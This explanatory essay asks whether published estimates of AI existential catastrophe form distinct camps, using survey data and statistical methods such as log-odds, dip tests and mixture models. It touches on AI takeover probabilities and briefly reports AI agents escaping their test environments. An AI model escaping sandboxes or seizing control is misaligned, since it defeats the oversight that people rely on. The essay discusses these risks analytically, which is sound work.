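# Do estimates of AI catastrophe fall into camps, and do the members of each camp converge?

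## What are the three camps said to be?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum where people have argued about AI risk since 2009. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about AI. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views within the week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

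Some forecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe below one in a million, while Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton's range is 10% to 20%, though he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

In a popular account, people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe fall into three camps. Researchers in or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, are nearly certain of catastrophe. Safety staff at AI companies give figures in the tens of percent. Optimists give figures below a few percent. A camp here is a group of people who share an employer, a circle or a stance, and membership should not depend on the number they give. That rule is harder to follow than it sounds, partly because people's numbers are often answers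 to different questions.

### What counts as doom

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent loss of control over the future is an example of the second. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, likewise treats existential risk as related to extinction risk but more broadly defined. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish existential risk from merely catastrophic risk. In their sense, a catastrophe affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but leaves room for recovery, while an existential catastrophe leaves none. So a disaster that killed a billion people would not be existential if civilisation could rebuild, but a totalitarian regime that could never be removed would be, even if everybody lived comfortably under it.

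People who state a p(doom) don't all use this definition. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The effect of the definition is easiest to see when one person answers several versions of the question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), published a set of such estimates in April 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces in full. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

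| Outcome | Probability | What the figure contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | the 22% for takeover; the 9% for other deaths; 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

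Any of the three rows could be quoted as Christiano's p(doom). A chart that used the second would place him among the company safety staff, while one that used the third would put him at nearly even odds. The rows also overlap. Only 11 of his 22 percentage points of takeover risk involve most people dying within the decade, so he thinks AI could quite easily take control and leave much of humanity alive. The row about deaths also covers outcomes short of extinction, because by "most" he meant more than half.

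Christiano also asked readers to treat his figures as imprecise, with only half a significant digit, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

Surveys add further wordings. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. His first question, given in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The outcome is close to Christiano's third row, but the question also specifies a cause. A respondent who expects a dictator to use perfectly obedient AI to hold power forever could therefore give Bensinger a number near zero and still give a high figure for a ruined future.

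### One figure from each camp

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is the natural spokesman for the camp around MIRI. In August 2025 he said the probability of human extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says*, a news item relaying The Times. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with him telling the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. The profile doesn't date the meeting.

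Soares's 95% assumes that the world does not change course, and he and Yudkowsky campaign for it to change course. A person could accept that figure and still hold a much lower overall estimate because they expect governments to step in. Christiano has also made a conditional statement that sounds more pessimistic than his overall estimate. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote, in a statement quoted by Axios, that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Read alone, that sounds like MIRI's view, but his 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover already allowed for efforts to prevent one. The condition may explain the difference, or he may have become more worried in the three years between, and the two statements are not enough to tell which.

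The figure for company safety staff comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Overnight on September 8–9, 2026, he publicly backed Coxon and wrote of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This estimate covers only literal extinction within ten years, and it is a lower bound, since he could have written the same sentence whether he believed 11% or 60%. His figure for the whole century, or for a loss of control that people survive, would presumably be higher. It is therefore hard to say how far his estimate is from Soares's, which has no date attached.

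Yann LeCun is the best-known optimist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs a company called AMI Labs. In September 2026 Axios quoted his view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which gives a number only to someone who already has a probability of nuclear war. The following month he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in that headline came from a different remark, about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, which he blamed on leaky sandboxes and poor oversight.

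LeCun is not the only sceptic. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that research on catastrophic AI risk often meets with scepticism, even from experts. But "optimist" is a poor name for some of the sceptics. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is optimistic only in that he dismisses the idea of extinction by 2030. He also says that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real, and he thinks that letting OpenAI and Anthropic get this far could turn out to rank among humanity's worst mistakes.

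One could list the members of MIRI's circle and the companies' safety teams from payrolls and friendships, but the optimists have no common employer or meeting place, and people usually recognise them by their low estimates. If a low estimate is what makes someone an optimist, then optimists agree by definition, and we learn nothing from their agreement. A fair test of whether they converge has to identify them by something else, such as their rejection of the argument that advanced AI would escape control.

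### Other ways to draw the lines

People inside the field divide it differently. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog describes two influential "scenes". One includes MIRI and LessWrong, along with Conjecture, Control AI and Pause AI, organisations that want to halt or slow AI development. The other includes Anthropic, along with Constellation, Redwood Research and METR, Berkeley institutions that work on practical safety techniques or on testing models. Neither scene includes the sceptics, since both consist of people who take the risk seriously. The first scene is, in aog's words, "united by high p(doom)", so the estimate is again part of what defines the group.

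An argument over a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders produced a finer division. One critic complained that the organisers had mostly reached a single circle, which he named after the effective altruism movement and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied with five clusters outside that circle: MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, and Anthropic. In a follow-up on his forum profile, he refers to "my comment above" and names the people he would invite from the clusters as critics of the consensus.

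Ngo groups people by intellectual outlook. He sets Anthropic apart because its people are more favorable to racing to build advanced AI than the Constellation circle is, though he does not claim that a coherent worldview lies behind this. He places himself in the sociopolitical cluster, which he admits is not very well defined. The critic he names for academic machine learning is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who put his own p(doom) above 80% in 2023, so academics can't be assumed to be optimists.

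The two schemes differ on where Anthropic belongs and on whether Pause AI and MIRI are one group or two. Both have a place for people whom the popular picture leaves out. In 2023, for example, Christiano ran a small research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and did not work for MIRI or an AI company. His 46% probability of a ruined future was also too high to make him an optimist.

A third approach sorts people by their reasons. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* puts public figures into four groups according to whether they think people can control AI from outside. The "tractable" group thinks external control is enough, the "serious" group thinks the problem is solvable with effort, the "severe" group thinks external control is inadequate, and the "near-certain" group thinks alignment is unsolvable. LeCun's complaint about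 leaky sandboxes is a fair example of "tractable" reasoning, because on that view better sandboxes would solve the problem.

The chart accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, due in spring 2027. According to *About the Authors* on the book's website, Leiss formerly held a research chair in risk communication at the University of Ottawa, and Smith is a professor of communication at Simon Fraser. Their interest in external control comes from the book's framework, which contrasts it with self-control as a fundamentally different approach to AI safety. They are also advocates, and in *Treacherous Tech* they call for an indefinite global pause on the most advanced AI. This does not make the grouping wrong, but they used their own judgement to decide which reasoning each person holds. They say they did not group people by the numbers "alone", which suggests that the numbers played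 some part, and "near-certain" itself describes a number.

### Four claims in one picture

Someone who says that estimates of AI catastrophe fall into three camps is usually asserting four things together:

1. The numbers bunch. Estimates concentrate around a few values, with few in between.
2. The bunches match the camps.
3. Members of a camp agree closely with one another.
4. Influence within the camp produced the agreement.

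Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

Estimates can cluster even when there are no camps. If a hundred people all held exactly Christiano's 2023 views, and half estimated the chance that most humans die while the other half estimated the chance of a ruined future, their answers would cluster at 20% and 46% even though they agreed completely. Rounding can also create clusters, since hardly anybody says 47% when they could say 50%.

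Even if the clusters do match camps, so that nearly every estimate above 95% comes from MIRI's circle, the members of that circle may not agree with each other. Half of them might give figures scattered between 30% and 90%. Whether two estimates are close also depends on how one measures the difference. Soares's 95% and Yudkowsky's 99.5% are only 4.5 percentage points apart, but if they answer the same question, Soares's figure leaves humanity ten times the chance of survival that Yudkowsky's does. Among optimists, estimates of 2% and one in a million are about two percentage points apart but differ by a factor of 20,000.

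Members of a camp could agree closely without influencing each other. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to spend a career at MIRI, and one who is sure that superintelligence means extinction will hesitate to join a company trying to build it, so hiring and resignations could produce like-minded groups. Shared evidence could also produce agreement, because company staff see models before the public does. Coxon alleges that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, some of the agreement in publicly stated estimates reflects similar phrasing rather than similar beliefs.

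These explanations are hard to separate. For example, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors), wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff may have become worried after years among worried colleagues, the most worried people may have joined first and risen to senior roles, or senior staff may see more of what the newest models can do.

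## How can clusters be told from one wide spread?

An invented example can show how much the choice of measure matters. Nine people, three in each camp, answer the same question over the same time horizon. The MIRI camp gives 90%, 95% and 99%, the company safety staff give 10%, 20% and 30%, and the optimists give 0.01%, 1% and 3%.

### Three ways to measure a gap

Percentage points are the plain difference between two probabilities, so 20% and 95% are 75 points apart.

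Each unit of the base-10 logarithm, log₁₀(p), corresponds to a factor of ten in the probability p. The logarithm of 0.01% is −4 and the logarithm of 1% is −2, so they are two units apart.

Log-odds start from the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. At 20% the odds are 1 to 4, so the log-odds are ln(1/4), or about −1.4. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, so the log-odds are ln(19), or about 2.9. The gap between 20% and 95% is therefore about 4.3 in log-odds.

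The table gives the distance from the lowest to the highest estimate in each camp.

| Camp | Estimates | Percentage points | Base-10 logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 90%, 95%, 99% | 9 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| Company safety staff | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20 | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| Optimists | 0.01%, 1%, 3% | 3 | 2.48 | 5.7 |

Which camp looks most united depends on the scale. In percentage points, the optimists' estimates are the closest together and the company staff's are the furthest apart. The order reverses in log-odds, because differences in log-odds reflect ratios of odds. The highest odds among the staff are about 4 times the lowest, compared with 11 times for MIRI and about 309 times for the optimists.

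Base-10 logarithms are the worst choice for comparing these camps. They shrink the gap between 20% and 95% to 0.68, about a third of the gap between two of the optimists, because everything from 10% to 100% fits into a single unit. The scale is sensible for very small risks, and one blogger has used it to plot a tournament's forecasts of AI extinction. But its distances change when the question is reworded. If the nine people instead stated the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe, their beliefs would be the same, but the MIRI range would grow from 0.04 to 1 and the optimists' range would shrink from 2.48 to 0.01. Distances in percentage points or log-odds would not change.

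The argument for using log-odds is that the same evidence shifts them by the same amount wherever a person starts. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much likelier that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Evidence that multiplies the odds by four would take one person from 20% to 50% and another from 95% to 98.7%. Both shifts are 1.4 in log-odds, though the second is less than four percentage points.

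Percentage points are often more useful than log-odds for making decisions. Somebody who weighs a policy by the expected number of lives it saves will care much more about the difference between 10% and 30% than between 0.01% and 1%. Log-odds also give a lot of weight to digits that people may not mean seriously. A person who says 0.01% probably hasn't ruled out 0.1%, yet on the log-odds scale those two are as far apart as 20% and 71%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst must either drop it or substitute another number.

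So neither scale is simply correct. If a camp's estimates look close together on one scale but far apart on the other, anyone who says its members agree has to specify which scale they mean.

### How much of the disagreement lies between camps

The between-group share is the fraction of the total variance in estimates that lies between camps. The total is the sum of the squared distances between each person's estimate and the average of all nine. The part within camps is the same sum, but with each distance measured from the average of the person's own camp.

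between-group share = 1 − (within camps / total)

*Miscellaneous Formulas*, a reference page on cluster analysis, lists this quantity as R². The share would be 100% if the camps differed but everybody within each camp gave the same number, and 0% if all the camps had the same average.

| Sum of squared distances | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Within MIRI | 40.7 | 3.0 |
| Within company safety staff | 200.0 | 0.9 |
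| Within optimists | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| All within camps | 245.3 | 22.4 |
| Total | 14,879 | 144.2 |
| Between-group share | 98% | 84% |

Differences between camps account for most of the disagreement on both scales, 98% in percentage points and 84% in log-odds. (On base-10 logarithms the share is about 73%.) In percentage points, most of the remainder comes from the company staff, while in log-odds over 80% of it comes from the optimists, largely because one of them answered 0.01%. If that person had said one in a million instead, the camps' share would have fallen to 71% in log-odds and stayed at 98% in percentage points. With small camps, it is worth checking how much a single extreme answer changes the result.

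Random grouping also produces a share above zero. If someone divided these nine estimates at random into three groups of three, the average share would be 25%, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. With ninety people it would be about 2%, so a share of 25% would be striking. The nine estimates can be divided into three equal groups in 280 ways, and the actual camps give the highest share of them all on both scales. A random division would do that only one time in 280. This calculation is valid only if whoever defined the camps did so before looking at the estimates.

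### The circularity trap

If a large population's estimates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, there would be no clusters. But if we split the range into equal thirds and called the people in them optimists, moderates and doomers, differences between the groups would still account for 8/9 of the variance, or about 89%. The variance of an even spread is its width squared, divided by 12, so each third, with a third of the full width, has only a ninth of the full variance.

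That share is higher than the one in the nine-person example in log-odds, and it comes entirely from the cutting. It rises with the number of camps. With *k* equal slices the share is 1 − 1/*k*², so ten slices of the same even spread would "explain" 99% of the variance. A bell curve cut into three equally large groups also gives a high share, about 79%.

Cormack wrote in *A Review of Classification*, "All collections of entities can be dissected: not all can be classified." He explained this with an image borrowed from Gengerelli. Two dense groups of buildings with empty land between them are two villages, but if the houses run on without a break, there is only one village, even if its two ends have different names.

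Using the same data to define groups and to test whether they differ is a mistake that statisticians call double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes an example in which all the observations come from a single bell curve. A clustering method still divides them into two groups, and a standard test then finds a significant difference between the groups because the method separated them. Gao, Bien and Witten found in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) that such tests have an "extremely inflated" false positive rate. The problem remains even when researchers use one dataset to define the groups and another to test the difference. For example, a 50% cutoff chosen from last year's survey would still separate high answers from low ones in this year's.

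Hartigan (1978), in *Asymptotic Distributions for Clustering Criteria*, worked out how small the variance within groups tends to be after the best possible split. An analyst can correct for the effect of splitting the data by comparing a result with that value instead of with zero. For p(doom), it is simpler to define the camps without looking at the estimates.

The choice between sorting people by argument and sorting them by number matters most for the optimists. Suppose the third optimist in the example rejects the argument that advanced AI would escape control, but gives 15% because of other dangers. Sorting by argument keeps this person among the optimists and widens the camp's range to 15 percentage points, while sorting by number moves the person to another camp, so the optimists still appear to agree.

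### Why different groups may not make separate peaks

Camps defined by employer can also have a high between-group share of variance when the estimates don't cluster. If MIRI's circle filled the top third of an even spread, company staff the middle and sceptics the bottom, the share would again be 8/9. The camps would really differ, but a chart of everyone's estimates would be flat. Testing for clusters therefore requires looking for peaks with gaps between them.

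Real groups can also merge into a single peak. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) uses survey data on Americans in their twenties to show that the theoretical curve for men's and women's heights together has one peak, though textbooks often give height as an example of a distribution with two. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations (a typical distance from the average) of 2.92 and 2.75 inches. Two bell curves of the same size and width make two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The averages here are 5.2 inches apart, and two peaks would require a gap of about 6.1 inches.

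The company staff in the example have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If two large camps of equal size each had a bell-shaped spread that wide, and one averaged 20%, the other would have to average above 40% for their combined estimates to form two peaks. Camps averaging 20% and 35% would disagree a good deal but still look like one group.

In small samples, people tend to see separate clusters even when there is only one spread. Schilling and colleagues describe twelve charts that Murphy made in 1964, each from 50 random draws from one bell curve. About eight of them could reasonably be called two-peaked. Bensinger's survey had only 44 replies, so two peaks in a chart of them would, by themselves, be weak evidence of separate camps.

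The number of peaks also depends on the scale. If a population's log-odds form one bell curve, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2, about two thirds of its estimates fall between 12% and 88%. On a chart in percentage points, the same estimates form two peaks, at about 2% and 98%, each nearly twice as high as the middle. This happens because log-odds stretch out the ends of the range, so converting back to percentages squeezes the estimates there together. The chart would seem to show a camp of optimists and a camp of doomers, although the population is a single group. One should therefore look for peaks on both scales.

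### Testing for more than one peak

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on the choice of bars in a chart. It uses a line that rises from 0 to 1, whose height at each probability is the fraction of people who gave that estimate or a lower one. The line is steep where many people give similar estimates and nearly flat where few do. If the estimates have a single peak, the line gets steeper up to the peak and then levels off. If they have two, it is steep, then flatter, then steep again.

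The dip is a measure of how far the line is from any single-peaked shape. Of all the single-peaked curves, one finds the curve that stays closest to the line, and takes the largest vertical gap that remains between them:

dip = min over single-peaked G of (max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|)

Here F is the line from the data and G is the candidate curve. The largest possible dip is 0.25, as Mächler notes in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*. It occurs when half the people give one number and the other half give another.

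To judge whether a dip is large, researchers draw many random samples of the same size from an even spread. The p-value is the fraction of these samples with a dip at least as big, and people usually reject the idea of a single peak when the p-value is below 5%. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the even spread because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked shape most easily confused with several peaks. This choice also means that the dip test would find no evidence of several peaks in the even spread whose thirds had a between-group share of 8/9.

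The dip test needs a fair number of people to detect clusters. Mächler applies it to 272 waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which have two peaks, and gets a p-value of about 0.002. For an example of 63 observations from the Hartigans' work, the dip is 0.0595 and the p-value is 0.087, which he considers too little evidence against a single peak. The manual for his software, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, has an example with two groups of 50 whose averages are three standard deviations apart. Although the groups are separate, the result is usually not significant. A dip test that finds nothing in a survey of a hundred people is therefore weak evidence that the field has no clusters.

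Very large samples have the opposite problem. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, note that the dip expected by chance shrinks as the sample grows, until the test rejects a single peak because of trivial irregularities. From a sample's dip, they subtract the average dip for evenly spread samples of the same size, then divide by the standard deviation of those dips. The result can be compared between surveys of different sizes, though they still recommend thinning out extremely large samples first.

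The bimodality coefficient, a popular shortcut for detecting clusters, is a poor fit for p(doom). It combines a distribution's lopsidedness with the heaviness of its tails, and a value above about 0.55 is supposed to suggest two or more peaks. In *Quantifying Polarization*, Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) tried it on 10,000 artificial data points that were most common at one end and steadily rarer towards the other. The coefficient can classify such data as strongly two-peaked, even though they have only one peak. Estimates of AI risk in percentage points could easily have the same shape, if most people give figures near zero and progressively fewer give higher ones.

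### Fitting several bell curves

A mixture model assumes that the estimates come from one or more overlapping bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the population. The analyst fits one curve, then two, three and so on. More curves always fit at least as well, so the analyst penalises each added curve and keeps the number that does best after the penalty. Unlike the dip test, the model also estimates where each cluster lies and how likely a given person is to belong to it.

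Three bell curves have eight adjustable numbers: three centres, three widths and two shares, with the last share following from the others. Fitting them to nine people would be meaningless. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022) simulated populations with known groups to estimate how many people would be enough, and they recommend 20 to 30 per group. The separation between groups mattered more than sample size. Mixture models reliably detected equally large groups when their centres were about three standard deviations apart, while k-means, a common method that puts each person wholly in one group, needed four. Beyond a sufficient sample size, adding people did not help distinguish groups that overlapped too much.

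Dalmaijer (2023), in *Tutorial*, calculates how many people a survey needs in total to include 30 from each group. Three equal groups require about 90 people. If one group makes up only a tenth of the population, the survey needs about 300. The camp around MIRI may be a small part of the field, so including enough of its members could require a large survey, and a camp with fewer than 30 members could never meet the target. These totals are only a rough guide for p(doom), which is one number, because the simulations behind the rule used two measurements per person.

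Mixture models assume more about the shape of the data than the dip test does, so they can detect groups that it misses. When the assumption is wrong, they find groups that don't exist. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, report that even slightly lopsided data can lead one family of these models to find too many groups. A model built from bell curves needs several of them to fit a single lopsided hump. A commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* shows this problem with artificial data. Estimates in percentage points are likely to be lopsided, so if a model finds three clusters in percentage points but only one in log-odds, the three clusters are probably an effect of the scale.

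Researchers who look for clusters also tend to find them. Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, reviewed 191 psychology studies that used clustering methods to sort people into groups. None reported a single group, and the median number of groups was three. They also simulated 200 people from a single population, with eight moderately correlated measurements for each. A mixture model found two to four clusters in all 1,000 runs, generally dividing people into those who scored low, middling or high on everything. Dalmaijer and colleagues found no false clusters in their own single-group tests, but their measurements were uncorrelated. A survey with several questions about AI risk would be closer to Toffalini's simulation, since a person who gives a high figure for extinction will probably give a high figure for loss of control too.

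### False peaks from rounding

Schilling and colleagues give an example of rounding in the self-reported heights of 77 male students. There is a spike at exactly six feet, apparently because students an inch or two shorter rounded up.

People round heavily when they estimate probabilities. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari studied answers from a large survey of older Americans. Respondents estimated the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years. Like p(doom), this is the probability of a rare disaster that few people can calculate. Of some 50,000 responses, 23.4% were exactly 50%, and only about 1% were not multiples of 5. 50% was almost five times as common as the average multiple of ten between 10% and 90%, and 25% and 75% were much more common than 35%, 45%, 55% or 65%. On a fine-grained chart,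 these answers would form a row of spikes whatever the respondents believed.

Many people who answer 50% in a survey may mean "I don't know". Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used a survey in which people first gave the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year. Someone who put the lowest at $600 should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $500, so if they then give that a 50% chance, the figure can't reflect a real belief. Using such comparisons, Gouret found that at least 65% of the fifties conveyed no information. A cluster at 50% in a survey on AI risk could likewise consist mostly of people who don't know, and it would be wrong to count them as a moderate camp.

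About half the respondents in Giustinelli and colleagues' study rounded less coarsely near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. Company staff who say 10%, 20% or 30% may therefore look more alike than they are. But even a little rounding near the ends can change the log-odds a lot. Rounding 0.2% to 1% raises them by 1.6, while rounding 47% to 50% raises them by only 0.12.

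Rounded answers also undermine the dip test. A single-peaked curve can jump only at its peak. If a tenth of all respondents say 10% and another tenth say 50%, no single-peaked curve can match both jumps, so the dip must be at least 0.05. In a survey of a thousand people, a dip that size is far larger than chance would produce from an even spread, so the test rejects a single peak even if the underlying beliefs have only one.

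Giustinelli and colleagues account for rounding by treating each answer as an interval. They infer its width from the person's other answers, so 50% from someone who elsewhere says 30% and 60% means roughly 45% to 55%. This method requires several answers per person, but an interview usually gives only a single p(doom). An analyst can still try plausible intervals, replace each answer with a random value from its interval, and repeat the test many times. If the peaks appear only in the original answers, rounding is the most likely explanation.

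## Do people in the same organisation or profession give similar estimates?

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey allows a comparison by employer, because he asked people where they worked and published an anonymised spreadsheet of their answers. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, an Oxford research institute that has since closed), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, at Berkeley) and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an employer, and none of them named DeepMind.

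The survey had two questions about the same loss of value, each with a different cause: too little technical research on AI safety (the research question), and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended (the misalignment question). The mean answer was about 30% to the research question and 40% to the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

The table gives the answers to the misalignment question, which is closer to what people usually mean by AI risk. The last column gives one reader's guesses of each employer's mean, posted in the comments on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* before Bensinger released the results.

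| Employer | Answers to the misalignment question (%) | Mean | Reader's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 66, 70, 70, 96, 98 | 80% | 60% |
| CHAI | 15, 63 | 39% | 18% |
| Open Philanthropy | 6, 35, 50, 50 | 35% | 8% |
| FHI | 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 40, 50, 50, 56 | 27% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2, 10, 22, 30, 30, 30 | 21% | 15% |

All five answers from MIRI are higher than any of the 22 answers from other employers. If people's employers had nothing to do with their answers, the chance of this would be 1 in 80,730. Respondents named their own employers, and the reader ranked MIRI first without having seen any answers, so the result isn't circular.

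But the people at MIRI didn't agree closely with each other. Their five answers had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, which means that two were at least 90% and the other three were between 60% and 70%. A mean of 80% makes the total 400 points. With a median of 70%, the three lowest add up to at most 210, so the two highest add up to at least 190. Neither can exceed 100, so both are at least 90. The two highest add up to at most 200, so the three lowest add up to at least 200, and since none of those is above 70, each is at least 60.

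The widest gap between neighbouring answers in the table, from 70% to 96%, is between two answers from MIRI. MIRI's lowest answer is within three percentage points of the highest answer from elsewhere, so a chart without the employers' names would not show a MIRI cluster.

On the research question, MIRI's five answers were 26%, 50%, 80%, 96% and 98%. The highest and lowest are 4.9 apart in log-odds, a wider gap than between 20% and 95%. The person who said 26% had said 66% for misalignment, and explained that humanity might solve alignment and still fail because whoever builds powerful AI applies the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might also be impossible, or it might always make AI less capable, so that competition leads to doom. More research would not necessarily help in any of these cases, so someone can be very worried about AI and still give a fairly low estimate on the research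 question.

Only five of the 17 recipients who worked at MIRI replied and named their employer. Sixteen respondents, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, gave single numbers but no employer. Their answers to the misalignment question ranged from 3% to 95%, with five at 70% or above.

### Outside MIRI, the employer hardly matters

The between-group share can be calculated from the spreadsheet. The last column gives the average for random groups of the same sizes.

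| Grouping | Share in percentage points | Share in log-odds | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five employers | 61% | 55% | 15% |
| Four employers, without MIRI | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Technical or strategy researchers | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Employers account for more than half the variance on both scales when MIRI is included, but slightly less than random groups would when it is left out. On the research question, with estimates measured in percentage points, the share falls from 58% to 19% without MIRI. The 22 people outside MIRI are too few to rule out a modest difference between, for example, OpenAI and FHI, but nothing in their answers suggests that OpenAI's staff formed a camp of their own in 2021. Estimates from OpenAI's staff ran from 2% to 30%, and six of the ten people at FHI gave estimates in the same range.

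Estimates did not clearly differ by type of work. Bensinger asked people whether they had done a lot of technical safety research, or a lot of governance research and strategy analysis. On the misalignment question, the 26 who ticked only the technical box had a mean of 42%, compared with 32% for the ten who ticked only the strategy box. More than half of that gap comes from four technical researchers who worked at MIRI, without whom the technical mean falls to 36%. The strategy researchers' estimates ranged from 6% to 95%, so knowing that someone is in that profession barely helps to predict their estimate.

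In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations (MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and CHAI) would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like his research question. In the survey, 19 technical or strategy researchers named one of these employers, and 11 of them (58%) gave more than 10%. Those 11 were all five people from MIRI and six of the other 14. Bensinger called the result "a far cry" from his prediction and thought that the field had partly changed since 2017.

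His prediction failed largely because of rounding, however. Five of the 19 answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have counted, and he would have been right. Ten percent is the most common answer to the research question in the whole survey, and people who give it probably don't mean to distinguish it from 11%.

### A lower estimate from much the same field

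In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. The mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 23%, and the median was 10%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 5%.

The median estimate in their survey was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's, although both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. The estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the definition of the outcome was broader than his misalignment question. It also covered deliberate misuse, wars that AI made possible, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls far short of its potential.

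Clarke and Bensinger discussed the discrepancy on the Effective Altruism Forum. MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's respondents explains little of it. MIRI supplied five of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey and one of 43 in the 2020 survey, but without those five, Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to 35% and his median stays at 30%. Bensinger also included OpenAI, which the 2020 survey did not, but OpenAI staff had the lowest mean in his table and so lowered his overall average.

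The 2020 survey also reached several smaller organisations, some of which did not work mainly on advanced AI. Their staff may have been less worried, but one can't check this without a breakdown of the 2020 answers by employer.

Bensinger objected to the 2020 survey's answer options. He had let people write any probability, while the 2020 survey offered a list from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. He argued that such a list makes low answers seem normal. That is plausible, but with fewer low options, a person who believes the risk is one in ten thousand would have to choose a number they considered too high. Nobody tested both formats on the same people, so the size of the effect is unknown.

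Clarke thought that the wording, random noise and Bensinger's employer might all have contributed. A future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even if the two are supposed to mean nearly the same thing. Some people in the 2020 survey may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction. Bensinger himself had warned that knowing he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high might have influenced respondents.

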